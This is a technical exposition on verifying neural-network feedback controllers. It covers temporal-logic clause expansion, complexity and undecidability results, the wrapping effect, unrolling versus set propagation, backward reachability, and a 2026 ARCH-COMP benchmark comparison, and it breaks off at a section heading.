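It is hard to say which decision was wrong. After the seventh, the aircraft was one unit to the right with three steps left, and three more turns to the right would have taken it to four units. The eighth decision, a turn back to the left, made failure unavoidable. A requirement on single decisions could have ruled out that turn by stating that the sideways offset plus the number of remaining steps must never be less than three. But finding this condition requires first reasoning about whole traces, to work out how far the aircraft can still move in the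 remaining steps. Methods that prove properties for unlimited time search for conditions of this kind.

### Expanding a formula over time steps

If the horizon is finite, the temporal operators are only abbreviations. Let pₜ be the atom "p holds at step t". Then □[a,b] p is pₐ ∧ … ∧ p_b, and ◇[a,b] p is pₐ ∨ … ∨ p_b. The formula "at some step from 0 to 9, p starts a run of at least five steps" becomes

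◇[0,9] □[0,4] p = (p₀ ∧ … ∧ p₄) ∨ (p₁ ∧ … ∧ p₅) ∨ … ∨ (p₉ ∧ … ∧ p₁₃).

These are ten cases of five atoms each, as with the ten pentagonal landing zones, and multiplying them out gives the same 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 clauses. Most of those clauses are superfluous here because the windows overlap, leaving only fourteen distinct atoms, whereas the landing zones had fifty.

Each clause picks one step from each of the ten windows. For example, the clause that picks step 4 from the first five windows and step 9 from the other five reduces to p₄ ∨ p₉ once repetitions are removed. This clause is necessary, because if p fails at steps 4 and 9, it cannot hold for five consecutive steps in the range. Any clause that contains p₄, p₉ and further atoms follows from this one and can be dropped. Once all such redundant clauses are dropped, the remaining ones correspond to the minimal sets of steps that include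 at least one step from every window.

The clauses can be counted from the gaps between chosen steps. If one marker is placed before step 0 and another after step 13, the chosen steps divide the distance of 15 between them into gaps. No gap may be longer than 5, or a whole window would fit inside it. Any two neighbouring gaps must add up to at least 6, or the step between them would be unnecessary. There are 61 ways to divide 15 like this, of which one gives a clause with two atoms, forty give three atoms, and twenty give four. A query for a counterexample therefore has 61 cases, each listing two to four steps at which p must fail.

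The saving depends on how the software converts the formula. A program that multiplies everything out before simplifying has to hold millions of clauses, while one that adds the windows one by one and discards implied clauses each time never holds more than 230. The number of clauses left after simplifying still grows, though more slowly. With twenty possible starting steps instead of ten, it rises from 61 to 1,810, compared with about 95 trillion for the plain expansion. The count also rises when p is more than one inequality, as it often is. If the goal is a rectangle, p is an "and" of four atoms, each clause with k steps splits into 4ᵏ clauses, and the 61 clauses become 7,696.

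"Until" shows an even larger difference. The formula φ U ψ with a window from 0 to 9 is an "or" of ten cases, one for each step t, in which ψ holds at t and φ holds at every earlier step. The cases have 1, 2, 3, … and 10 atoms, so the plain expansion has 10! = 3,628,800 clauses, but ten clauses are enough. One requires ψ to hold at some step from 0 to 9. The other nine require, for each step t from 0 to 8, that φ holds at t or ψ holds at or before t.

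Other temporal requirements are short from the start. "Every trigger is followed by a response within k steps" is □(a ⇒ ◇[0,k] r), where a is the trigger and r the response. For each step t it gives one clause,

¬aₜ ∨ rₜ ∨ rₜ₊₁ ∨ … ∨ rₜ₊ₖ.

If a property requires a response within k steps of every trigger, its violation is already a short DNF. Each case is a trigger at some step and then k + 1 steps without a response. If triggers can occur at 100 steps and k is 5, the query has 100 cases of seven atoms each. Bollig's threshold example is of this type. The number of temporal operators is therefore a poor guide to the size of the query. An "always" around an "eventually" gives an "and" of "or"s, which verifiers accept as it stands. An "eventually" around an "always" gives the reverse, an "or" of "and"s.

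A short clause can still take a lot of work to prove. As with any "or", the verifier may have to split the starting region, in this case separating vehicles that are at the goal at step 4 from those that get there only by step 9. An atom such as p₉ also describes the state after nine rounds of the loop, so the graph must contain nine linked copies of the network and the plant.

### One evaluation

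The difficulty depends on the size of the formula and also on how hard the question is for the best possible program.

For a single evaluation of a ReLU network, deciding whether some input satisfies given linear constraints on input and output is NP-complete. This means that one can check a proposed solution in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and that every other problem with this property can be translated into it efficiently. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. Guy Katz and colleagues published the NP-completeness result in 2017. According to Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange later repaired some flaws in the proof, mainly in how it represented real numbers.

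The easier half of the proof is that solutions can be checked. If someone supplies the on/off state of every ReLU, linear programming settles the rest in polynomial time. For the harder half, Bollig translates 3SAT, a classic NP-complete problem, into a network. A 3SAT formula is an "and" of clauses with three literals each (a literal is a true/false variable or its negation), and the problem is to find truth values that satisfy all of them. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. For the clause "r₁ or r₂ or r₃", the network computes

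1 − ReLU(1 − r₁ − r₂ − r₃),

which is 0 if all three are false and 1 otherwise. Where the clause contains a negated variable, 1 − r takes the place of r. The network adds up these values, and for k clauses the query demands that the sum equal k.

An input of ½ would be neither true nor false, so a second group of neurons excludes such values. The expression ReLU(r − ½) + ReLU(½ − r) − ½ is 0 only when r is 0 or 1, and the query requires it to be 0 for every variable. The inputs that satisfy the query are then exactly the solutions of the 3SAT formula, so a fast verifier for all networks would also solve 3SAT quickly.

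Proving a requirement means showing that no input violates it, which makes the problem coNP-complete. A counterexample can always be checked quickly, but no known form of proof that none exists is always short. These worst-case results don't mean that a typical trained network is hard to verify.

Bollig proves that queries in which "and" and "or" alternate to any depth are also NP-complete, as long as the question is only whether satisfying values exist. A solver can guess the right branch of each "or" along with the states of the ReLUs, then check the guess. The millions of clauses in the plain expansion come from converting the query to normal form, and the nested query itself is no harder in this sense than an ordinary one.

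### A fixed number of evaluations

Bollig's result also allows several networks in one formula, and these can be copies of the same network. A loop that runs for ten steps can therefore be written as a formula with ten copies, where the output of each copy determines the input of the next. If the plant is linear or piecewise linear, any requirement with a finite horizon is decidable, meaning some program gives the correct answer to every instance in finite time.

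For other plants, decidability depends on the equations. If they contain nothing more complex than products of variables, the question remains decidable by a theorem of Alfred Tarski, though the running time of the algorithms can grow doubly exponentially. If they contain exponential functions, it is not known whether the question is decidable. Bollig shows that deciding all formulas about networks with ReLU, the S-shaped activation functions sigmoid and tanh, and a logarithmic variant of ReLU is equivalent to an open problem that Tarski posed about real numbers with exponentiation. This uncertainty arises even for a single evaluation of the network.

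Even in the piecewise-linear case, a loop can produce a very complicated function from a very simple one. The tent map is the usual example. On the interval from 0 to 1 it is

T(x) = 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − ½),

a network with two ReLUs. It rises from 0 to 1 on the left half of the interval and falls back to 0 on the right half, so it has two linear pieces. Applying T again sends each half over the whole interval, and each of the two pieces becomes a complete tent. T(T(x)) therefore has four pieces. After n steps there are 2ⁿ, each with slope 2ⁿ or −2ⁿ.

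Twenty steps use forty ReLUs, half of which are always on because x is never negative. The other twenty can be on or off in every combination, which gives 1,048,576 linear pieces. The starting points from which the state exceeds 0.9 at step 20 form 524,288 separate intervals. Listing them all would be impractical, but a verifier only has to find one to answer a query.

Many loops produce fewer pieces than the tent map. The loop that halves x at each step keeps a single piece however long it runs, and a controller that steadily moves the state towards a target may behave more like that loop. The number of pieces also needn't matter for the property being checked. For example, checking a single step is enough to show that the tent map sends every point between 0 and 1 to a point in the same interval, so a state that starts there stays there forever, however many pieces there are.

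### Loops without a last step

No program can always find such an argument when one is needed. Schilling and Zimmermann prove that it is undecidable whether a loop with a ReLU controller has any trace from a given set of starting states to a given set of target states. This means that no program, however long it runs, can answer every instance correctly.

Their proof turns a program for a two-counter machine into a network. A two-counter machine is a simple computer whose memory consists of two whole numbers, c₀ and c₁, and the number of the current program line. Its instructions are to add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from a counter (unless it is at 0), jump to another line if a counter is 0, and stop. It can still carry out any computation, given enough time, and Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that no program can determine for every such machine whether it ever stops.

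The network takes the line number and the two counters as its three inputs, and its three outputs are their values one instruction later. A compact version of the construction goes as follows. Let z be the current line number minus ℓ. The expression

aₗ = ReLU(z + 1) − 2ReLU(z) + ReLU(z − 1)

is 1 when the machine is at line ℓ and 0 at every other line. If line ℓ adds 1 to c₀, the network adds aₗ to c₀. If line ℓ is a jump that depends on c₀, the network computes ReLU(aₗ + ReLU(1 − c₀) − 1). This is 1 only if the machine is at line ℓ and c₀ is 0, and multiplying it by the length of the jump gives the correction to the line number. The plant does nothing except pass the network's output back as the next state. The loop reaches a state with the stop line's number exactly when the machine stops.

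Someone could write a program that looks for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and convert it into such a network. A verifier that could decide whether the loop ever reaches the stop line would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742.

The network is small by the usual measures. Schilling and Zimmermann need six hidden layers and whole-number weights, and in another version one wide hidden layer is enough. A single evaluation was hard to verify because the input region contained infinitely many points. Here there is only one starting state, so there is only one trace, and anyone can follow it by running the loop. But if the trace hasn't reached the target yet, there is no general way to tell whether it will.

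Reachability is still semi-decidable if the plant is piecewise linear. A program can test whether the target is reachable in 0 steps, then in 1 step, then in 2, and so on, because each of these questions is decidable. It will find a trace that reaches the target if one exists, and will otherwise run forever. Schilling and Zimmermann extend this result to a broader class of plants, including some that switch between several linear modes, as models of adaptive cruise control do.

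When the target is a set of dangerous states, this search eventually finds every unsafe loop. No program can do the same for safe loops, because running it alongside the search would always produce an answer, and the problem is undecidable. Any sound method for proving safety over unlimited time must therefore fail on some safe loops, though it may still succeed on the particular loop an engineer cares about.

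### Bounded states and older results

The counters in this proof can grow without limit, unlike the state of any real vehicle. Restricting the state to a bounded region doesn't help, because a number between 0 and 1 can store an unlimited counter. In *Deciding stability and mortality of piecewise affine dynamical systems*, Blondel, Bournez and colleagues (2001) let the interval from 0 to ½ stand for a counter value of 0, the interval from ½ to ¾ for 1, the interval from ¾ to ⅞ for 2, and so on. Halving the number's distance from 1 adds 1 to the counter, doubling that distance subtracts 1, and the counter is 0 when the number is below ½. Two such numbers, with the program line added to one of them as a whole number, hold the entire state of a two-counter machine.

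The idea of computing with a bounded network is older. As Schilling and Zimmermann recount, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed in 1991 that questions about unlimited runs are undecidable for networks whose activation function is in effect a ReLU cut off at 1. Their networks correspond to piecewise-linear maps with many state variables. *Computability with low-dimensional dynamical systems* (Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon, 1994) reduced the number of variables to two. Blondel and colleagues report that fewer than 800 linear pieces are enough to make it undecidable whether a given starting point ever reaches a state that no longer changes.

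These results concern whether a given trace reaches a target. Engineers often want to know about all traces, for instance whether the controller brings the system to rest from every starting state. This is harder to prove undecidable because the proof must account for every point of the state space, including points that don't correspond to any state of the encoded machine. The interval encoding solves this problem because every point in an interval represents the same counter value. Blondel and colleagues used it to show that no program can decide whether every trace of a piecewise-linear map with two state variables converges to the origin.

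Their map is discontinuous at the boundaries between intervals, so a ReLU network, which always computes a continuous function, can't reproduce it. *The stability of saturated linear dynamical systems is undecidable*, by Blondel, Bournez and colleagues, removes this limitation with a result that covers both continuous maps with three state variables and the loop xₖ₊₁ = σ(Axₖ), where A is a matrix and σ clips every component to the range [−1, 1]. Since σ(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1, each step of the loop is a small ReLU network.

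All these proofs rely on exact real numbers, whose infinitely many digits serve as memory. If a computer simulates the whole loop in floating-point arithmetic, the state is a finite pattern of bits, so every trace eventually repeats and the question becomes decidable in principle. But a state of just three 32-bit numbers has 2⁹⁶ possible patterns, or about 8 × 10²⁸, which is too many to check one by one.

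### Cases that remain decidable

With one state variable and a continuous piecewise-linear map f that keeps 0 at 0, convergence is easy to decide. Blondel and colleagues prove that every trace converges to 0 exactly when f(x) < x and f(f(x)) < x for all positive x, and the opposite inequalities hold for all negative x. A program can test this by checking finitely many linear pieces. For example, f(x) = −2ReLU(x) + ¼ReLU(−x) passes the test. Its trace from 1 is 1, −2, ½, −1, ¼, …. The state doubles in size at every other step, but the loop converges because every two steps together halve it.

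Reachability in one dimension is less well understood. In 2001, Blondel and colleagues knew of no algorithm that decides whether a trace ever reaches a point and stays there, even for maps with only two pieces, if the maps can have jumps.

For the loop xₖ₊₁ = σ(Axₖ), convergence is decidable if A is symmetric. For general A, a procedure can confirm every stable loop. It first checks that every trace would shrink to 0 without the cut-off σ. It then computes the image of the cube of all states between −1 and 1 after one step, two steps, and so on, until the image lies strictly inside the cube. From then on the cut-off never acts, so the loop is linear and converges. On an unstable loop, the procedure may run forever. For reachability, by contrast, search was sure to find only the failures.

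For some unstable loops, every counterexample is an infinite trace that never repeats. A trace that repeats itself without ever being at 0 proves that a loop is unstable, and a program can find every loop that has one. If all unstable loops had such a trace, running this search in parallel with the procedure would decide stability, which is undecidable.

Without the cut-off, the loop is xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ. Deciding whether its trace ever meets a given plane (or, with more variables, a hyperplane) is the Skolem–Pisot problem. The survey *Decidability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems* reports that this problem is decidable in small dimensions and NP-hard in general. No algorithm for all dimensions is known, even though the loop contains no neural network.

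## Checking a loop for a fixed number of steps

A single-pass verifier can also help check a loop when the number of steps, H, is fixed. Let g(x) = P(x, f(x)) be one step of the loop, in which the network f outputs a command and the plant P moves to its next state. Because g is a computation graph, a tool such as α,β-CROWN can bound its output over a box of states. The remaining task is to extend this from one step to H steps.

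### One round at a time or all rounds at once

Set propagation handles one step at a time. The program starts with the box X₀ of initial states and computes a set X₁ that encloses g(x) for every x in X₀. It then computes X₂ from X₁ in the same way, and so on up to X_H. Each set encloses the reachable set at its step, so if none of them touches an obstacle, no trace hits an obstacle at any of these steps. Li and colleagues describe this procedure for α,β-CROWN, which bounds each state variable separately, so it produces a box at every step.

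Unrolling joins H copies of g into a single graph, g(g(…g(x₀)…)), and bounds that graph over X₀. Li and colleagues build a similar graph for planning, where the inputs are the commands for the next H steps and the output is their total cost. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) calls the first method concrete and unrolling symbolic, and names scalability as the main problem with unrolling.

Many temporal requirements become simple checks on the sets. "Always p" holds if p is true throughout every Xₖ. For "every trigger is followed by a response within m steps", the program can start a new propagation from the part of each Xₖ where the trigger occurs.

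However, a set doesn't record which starting state led to which of its points. This makes it hard to check a requirement that compares two steps, such as that a vehicle is always slower than it was ten steps earlier. It also means that a failed check is not a counterexample, because the part of X₇ that overlaps an obstacle may contain only states that no trace reaches. In the unrolled graph, all the states are functions of the same x₀, so an attack can search there for a starting state that leads to a collision.

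### Why boxes grow

Suppose a loop contains no network and each round rotates its state, a point in the plane, by 45 degrees around the origin. The initial set is the square [−1, 1]².

After one round, the square's corners lie on the axes, √2 ≈ 1.41 from the origin. The smallest upright box around it is [−√2, √2]². Set propagation with boxes passes this larger box to the next round, turns it, and puts another box around the result, which gives [−2, 2]². Every round multiplies the side length by √2, so after ten rounds the box is (√2)¹⁰ = 32 times as wide as the original and has 1,024 times the area. The true set stays the same size, and after ten rounds it has turned by 450 degrees and covers the original square again.

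Researchers call this the wrapping effect. Each new box adds four corners of unreachable states, and the verifier treats those states as reachable in the next round.

Unrolling avoids the problem here. If R is the matrix of a 45-degree turn, the state after ten rounds is x₁₀ = R¹⁰x₀. Bound propagation from the output back to the input multiplies the matrices first and applies the initial state's ranges only at the end. The product R¹⁰ is a turn by 90 degrees, which sends (a, b) to (−b, a), so both coordinates stay between −1 and 1, and these bounds are exact.

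Wrapping affects even stable loops. If each round also shrinks the state by 20%, every trace converges to the origin, and after ten rounds the true set reaches only to ±0.11. The boxes still grow by a factor of 0.8 · √2 ≈ 1.13 per round and reach ±3.4. They would shrink only if the loop shrank the state by more than 29% per round.

Cutting the initial set into pieces helps, at a price. Return to the loop without shrinking and cut each side of the square into k equal parts. Each piece still grows 32-fold in ten rounds, but it starts smaller, and the bound over all pieces is 1 + 31/k. With k = 31 there are 961 pieces and the bound is 2 instead of 32. A bound of 1.1 takes 96,100 pieces. With six uncertain state variables instead of two, the number of pieces is k⁶, which is why *Annotated PhD Thesis Proposal* (2025) describes splitting as a strategy that scales poorly with the dimension of the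 state. (A disc around the square would settle the matter for every horizon, since turning maps the disc to itself, but looking for such a set is a different method.)

In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) measured the growth on a loop with a real network. Their simulated rover drives at 1 metre per second, and a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons steers it using an inexact estimate of its position and heading. They computed the set of states from which the rover might hit a round obstacle in two ways. One used NNV 2.0, a set-propagation tool that put a new box around the set at every step. The other calculated a safety value at every point of a grid, so it didn't need to enclose the set in boxes. NNV's set was 1.86 times as large as the grid method's for a horizon of half a second,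 and 3.17 times as large for 2.5 seconds.

The ratio barely rose over the last half second, from 3.15 to 3.17, so looseness builds up more slowly in this loop than in the turning square. The true looseness is probably somewhat larger than these ratios, because the grid method took its bounds on the network's output from α,β-CROWN and so was somewhat loose itself. The grid method was also much faster, taking about half a minute on a graphics processor against 15 minutes on 24 processor cores. But its grid had 100 points for each of three state variables, or a million in all. At the same spacing, a drone with twelve state variables would need 10²⁴ points.

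### Losing the link between network and plant

An analysis can also lose information within a single round, even when the state is a single number. Suppose the plant is xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + uₖ and the network computes the command uₖ = −½xₖ, so each round halves the state. If x lies between −1 and 1, the network's output lies between −½ and ½. An analysis that tracks only these two ranges must allow for x = 1 together with u = ½, so it bounds the next state between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten such rounds, its bound is about 58, while the true bound is below 0.001.

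This happens when one tool bounds the network and another bounds the plant, with only an interval passing between them. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) includes such a baseline, CL-CROWN. Bounding g as one graph removes the problem, because x + u then simplifies to ½x before any ranges are substituted. Tools that keep the plant separate have to pass on more than an interval to avoid it. For example, *Efficient interaction-aware interval analysis of neural network feedback loops* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2024) bounds the plant through its rates of change, in a form that captures how the plant and network interact.

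*Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* also shows that a method with splitting can outperform a more computationally demanding one without it. The test used a simple plant, with position and velocity as its state, and a network with two layers of five ReLUs. Linear programming on a divided initial set gave reachable sets five times as tight as an earlier method based on semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation that needs more computation, and took 150 times less computing time. The earlier method had not divided the initial set, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the splitting from that of the relaxation. A plant with two state variables is also the easiest case for splitting.

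### The cost of unrolling

Unrolling preserves every dependence through to the end, but it makes the graph H times as deep. To bound an unstable ReLU with lines, a verifier needs a range for that ReLU's input. Li and colleagues explain that the tightest range comes from running a separate substitution from that point back to the graph's input. In a network with L layers, this takes 1 + 2 + … + L substitutions through single layers, or about L²/2. Set propagation repeats that work H times. The unrolled graph has HL layers, so it takes about (HL)²/2 substitutions, H times as many as set propagation. A graphics processor can manage this for fifty rounds of a small controller.

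Splitting on ReLUs is a bigger problem. If each round has ten unstable ReLUs, set propagation has to consider at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations per round, or 10,240 over ten rounds. The unrolled graph has a hundred unstable ReLUs and up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰. Branch and bound usually has to visit only a small part of them, but the search can still grow much larger than it would one round at a time.

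Unrolling also stops being exact once the loop contains a ReLU whose state is undecided. The gap between its upper and lower lines in the first step passes through every later copy, and each copy can widen it. Some verifiers give looser bounds on the unrolled graph than they do step by step, which led Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab (2022) to compare the two approaches in *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems*. They prove that unrolling can significantly reduce the compounding of errors for a broad class of verifiers that relax a network layer by layer.

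Unrolling can give looser bounds than set propagation, even though it discards less information. A verifier chooses the lines that bound each ReLU by rules of thumb that depend on the ranges computed so far, and a tighter range can lead it to choose a line that gives a looser bound later. If both methods used the same lines around every ReLU, unrolling could never be worse, because set propagation finds the maximum of each state variable separately and adds the results, and the maximum of a sum is never larger than the sum of the maxima.

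Set propagation also leaves time for a more thorough analysis of each round. The tent map from the previous section has one state variable, and a continuous function of one variable always sends an interval to an interval. A program that finds the exact range in each round can therefore keep only that range for the next round, and the result stays exact. It needs at most two cases per round, or forty for twenty rounds, while the unrolled graph has over a million linear pieces. Wrapping can occur only when at least two state variables depend on each other.

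### Better shapes and mixed schedules

Most tools for closed loops still use set propagation but replace the box with a shape that causes less wrapping, such as a zonotope. A zonotope is a centre point plus a sum of line segments, each scaled by any factor from −1 to 1. The turned square is a zonotope with two segments, and turning it again only turns the segments, so the set does not grow over the example's ten rounds. When a set passes through an unstable ReLU, the tool adds a segment for the gap between the two lines. With 100 unstable ReLUs per round, fifty rounds would add 5,000 segments. Tools therefore merge segments from time to time, and each merge brings back some wrapping.

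Taylor models are polynomials in the initial state plus an interval for the remaining error. They suit plants that follow differential equations, because a polynomial in time also encloses the states between two control steps. A check at the control steps alone could miss a drone passing through a thin wall between them. Boxes are still a good choice when speed matters most. In *Interval reachability of nonlinear dynamical systems with neural network controllers*, Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023) build a larger system that describes how the bounds of the box move, so simulating a single trajectory of that system encloses the states over the whole horizon.

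*Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2025) adds two-valued variables to a zonotope, so that a single set can represent the output of a whole ReLU network exactly, even where that output is bent or non-convex. But if every unstable ReLU in every round contributes a two-valued variable, checking whether the final set touches an obstacle is again a search over the combinations of ReLU states.

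Another option is to unroll a few rounds, put a box around the result, and continue from that box. The turning square shows how much depends on the schedule:

| Rounds between boxes | Bound after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 |

Drawing a box after every second round adds no error, because two rounds turn the square by 90 degrees and it fits its box exactly. Drawing one after every fifth round doubles the bound, even though the program does more unrolling. For a real loop, nobody knows in advance when to draw the boxes. *Annotated PhD Thesis Proposal* criticizes an earlier method by Sidrane and colleagues for alternating between the two kinds of step on a schedule fixed beforehand, with no clear way to choose it.

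*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) checks controllers that work from camera images by computing a fixed number of steps, m, at a time. The method divides the state space into rectangular cells and marks those that cover the initial set. It then computes the set reachable from each marked cell in m steps, covers the result with cells, and repeats. This gives reachable sets only at steps m, 2m, 3m and so on, so the algorithm has to compute the sets for the steps in between separately. It stops at a maximum step, or earlier if the reachable set becomes one that the loop cannot leave.

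### Working back from the target

All these methods start from the initial states. A program can also start from an obstacle and compute which states lead into it. If none of those states is an initial state, the loop is safe.

The direction of the analysis matters because a larger starting set leads to looser boxes. Suppose an obstacle in the turning example is a square with sides of 0.2, centred on an axis, and we want to prove that the state is outside it at step 10. Working forward, the boxes grow to ±32, so the proof works only if the obstacle's centre is more than 32.1 from the origin. Working backward, the obstacle's box grows from ±0.1 to ±3.2, which reduces the required distance to 4.2, still more than the exact value of 1.1.

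Working backward through a network is difficult because many different states can produce the same command, and a tool has to describe all of them. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) finds the same trade-off as in the forward direction. Going back one step at a time adds error at each step, while using constraints for several steps together gives tighter sets but harder optimisation problems. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2025), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, compute the backward sets exactly, but only for linear plants.

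*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) extends the backward approach to nonlinear plants with disturbances and combines it with forward analysis. Because a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, can give one state several possible successors, the backward analysis looks for states that may reach an obstacle under some disturbance and states that must reach a goal under every disturbance. The computed set for the obstacle can be too large but must not leave out any such state. The set for the goal can be too small but must not be too large, since a single wrongly included state would make the proof unsound.

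Akinwande and colleagues give one algorithm for the sets that may be too large and three for those that may be too small, each with a different balance of precision and speed. They report that the algorithms clearly outperform earlier backward methods on their benchmarks and that combining the forward and backward directions improves reachability analysis overall.

When the specification is to reach a goal, the forward condition allows each starting state to reach it at a different step, but the backward condition requires a single step at which the computed set contains all the starting states. If some vehicles pass through the goal at step 4 and others at step 9, the loop can satisfy the forward condition and fail the backward one.

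Meeting in the middle doesn't always reduce the error from wrapping. In the turning example, five forward rounds with boxes enlarge the initial set by a factor of 5.7, and five backward rounds with inner boxes shrink the goal by the same factor. For the check to succeed, the goal must still be 32 times as wide as the initial set, as with ten forward rounds. Meeting in the middle is more likely to help when doubling the size of the set more than doubles the looseness, as happens with strongly curved functions.

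### The closed-loop competition of 2026

ARCH-COMP is a yearly event for tools that verify physical systems, and one of its categories covers systems with neural-network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth round of that category. Four tools ran on 12 benchmarks, using the same hardware, and the organisers chose not to rank them.

CORA propagates polynomial zonotopes, which can have curved edges, through both the plant and the network. JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and ordinary zonotopes for the network. CROWN-Reach extends α,β-CROWN to closed loops, a feature that *NNV 2.0* listed as missing in 2023. It combines the network's linear bounds with Taylor models of the plant and splits the initial set when the result is too loose. The fourth tool, immrax, propagates boxes or polytopes and assumes that the controller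 reacts continuously, but in the benchmarks the controller updates its command only at fixed intervals.

The controllers are small. None has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, although verifiers handle much larger networks in isolation. The requirements are simple too. There is no standard format for them, so the organisers circulate them as plain text, and sorted by temporal form they look like this:

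| Form of the requirement | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| always inside a permitted region | cruise control, a cart with a rotating weight (first requirement), double pendulum, airplane, spacecraft docking |
| always outside a forbidden region | aircraft collision avoidance, attitude control |
| always inside a region during a later time window | single pendulum, CartPole |
| inside a region at some time | the cart with the weight (second requirement), unicycle |
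| always outside an obstacle, and in the goal at the end | navigation |
| reach a region and remain there | quadrotor |

Only the quadrotor's requirement nests one temporal operator in another, and it simplifies to a formula with no nesting. The drone must bring its altitude into a band and remain there up to the horizon of 50 steps. If pᵢ means that the altitude is in the band at step i, then with no deadline for arriving and no minimum stay, the requirement is (p₀ ∧ … ∧ p₅₀) ∨ (p₁ ∧ … ∧ p₅₀) ∨ … ∨ p₅₀. Every earlier case implies the last one, so the formula reduces to p₅₀. The competition therefore provides a good deal of evidence about long loops but almost none about complicated temporal formulas.

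Most benchmarks were no great obstacle. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved the cruise control, unicycle, single-pendulum and attitude-control requirements, each within about 11 seconds. The same three tools refuted the airplane requirement within seven seconds each, by finding a trace that breaks it. The harder cases were these:

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
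| Quadrotor | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s, 1,024 pieces | proved only for a much smaller initial set |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | no answer | proved, 67 s, 225 pieces | proved, 825 s, 72 pieces |
| Navigation, standard controller | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s, 640 pieces | no answer |
| Navigation, robust controller | proved, 2.3 s | proved, 22 s, 25 pieces | proved, 7.6 s |
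| Docking | no answer | no result listed | proved only with velocity ranges halved |
| CartPole | proved only with initial ranges cut to 40% | no answer | no result listed |

Sasaki and colleagues report that the same 12 benchmarks had essentially the same proved, refuted and open instances as in 2025. The main change was that JuliaReach ran faster.

### Plant, network or requirement

The navigation benchmark shows that a network's training affects how hard it is to verify. A robot has to drive around an obstacle to a goal, and the benchmark has two controllers for the same plant that have the same layers and differ only in their training. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The other was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points, so that small changes in the state have less effect on the command. CORA took 180 times as long to verify the first controller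 as the second, and JuliaReach could verify only the second.

Network size explains little of the difficulty of verifying the quadrotor. Its controller has three hidden layers of 64 neurons, the same as the attitude controller that three tools verified in three to seven seconds. But the quadrotor has twelve state variables instead of six, and six of them start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4, while the ranges in the attitude benchmark are only 0.01 wide. JuliaReach succeeded once the six ranges shrank to a hundredth of their width, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume. The effects of the plant and the initial set are hard to separate because nonlinear equations of motion cause little error on a tiny set and a lot on a large one. CORA's use of curved sets may be why it needed so much less time than CROWN-Reach, though the competition didn't test that explanation.

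CartPole, in which a moving cart balances a pole, is hard because it has so many rounds. Its controller acts every 0.02 seconds and the requirement extends to 10 seconds, so a trace contains 500 rounds, while no other benchmark has more than 50. If each round made the enclosure just 1% too wide, it would be 1.6 times as wide as it should be after 50 rounds and about 145 times after 500. The requirement is too strict to allow that much widening, since position, angle and angular velocity must all end up within 0.001 of zero after starting from ranges up to a hundred times as wide. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the high frequency of the control steps also contributes to the difficulty. CORA's proof covers only 40% of the initial range in each of four variables, or about 2.6% of the original volume.

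For docking, the report contains two explanations. A spacecraft approaches another one and must keep its speed below a limit that falls with the distance:

√(vₓ² + v_y²) ≤ 0.2 + 2n√(sₓ² + s_y²), with n = 0.001027.

The organisers blame this formula, the only nonlinear requirement in the competition. CORA's developers write that their reachable set "explodes over time" although simulations look stable. Because the plant is linear, the growth most likely comes from the network's enclosure and how it feeds back into the state.

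A third reason may be that some traces start very close to the speed limit. At the nearest corner of the initial set, where both position coordinates are 70, the limit is 0.403. The initial velocities go up to 0.28 in each direction, which gives a speed of 0.396. This is less than 2% below the limit, so almost any looseness in the first few rounds spoils the proof. With the velocity ranges halved, the highest initial speed at that corner is 0.198, about half the limit, and JuliaReach proves the requirement in seven seconds with the same nonlinear formula. α,β-CROWN also has relaxations for squares and square roots, so these operations alone are not prohibitively hard. The nonlinear formula adds to the difficulty, but the thin margin probably matters more.

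In the aircraft collision benchmark, tools could check a simplified version of the requirement. Nine networks advise a pilot once per second, and for most advisories the pilot may choose between three accelerations. The original requirement covers every choice, so ten steps can produce up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences. The organisers let tools assume instead that the pilot follows a single rule, either always picking the middle acceleration or always picking the one that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder. The second rule makes the worst choice at each step, which may not give the worst sequence, because a different choice now might lead the networks to give worse advice later. A proof under either rule is therefore not a proof of the original requirement, although a collision found under either rule refutes it, because the rule uses only choices the pilot is allowed to make.

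The results also depend on how a tool models the loop. On the single pendulum, immrax found a violation where the other three tools found a proof, because immrax models a controller that reacts continuously, and this controller fails to bring the pendulum into the permitted range in time. Both results can be correct because they apply to different systems. For attitude control, the report's table lists a violation for immrax, but its text describes a successful proof.

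## Writing the specification into the network

A computation graph can contain the specification as well as the network and the plant. Operations added at the end of the graph turn the whole trace into one number, which is positive if the trace satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. Proving that every trace from X₀ satisfies the formula then means proving that this number is positive for every x₀ in X₀. A single-pass verifier can check that because it is one inequality with no "and" or "or".

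### From truth values to margins

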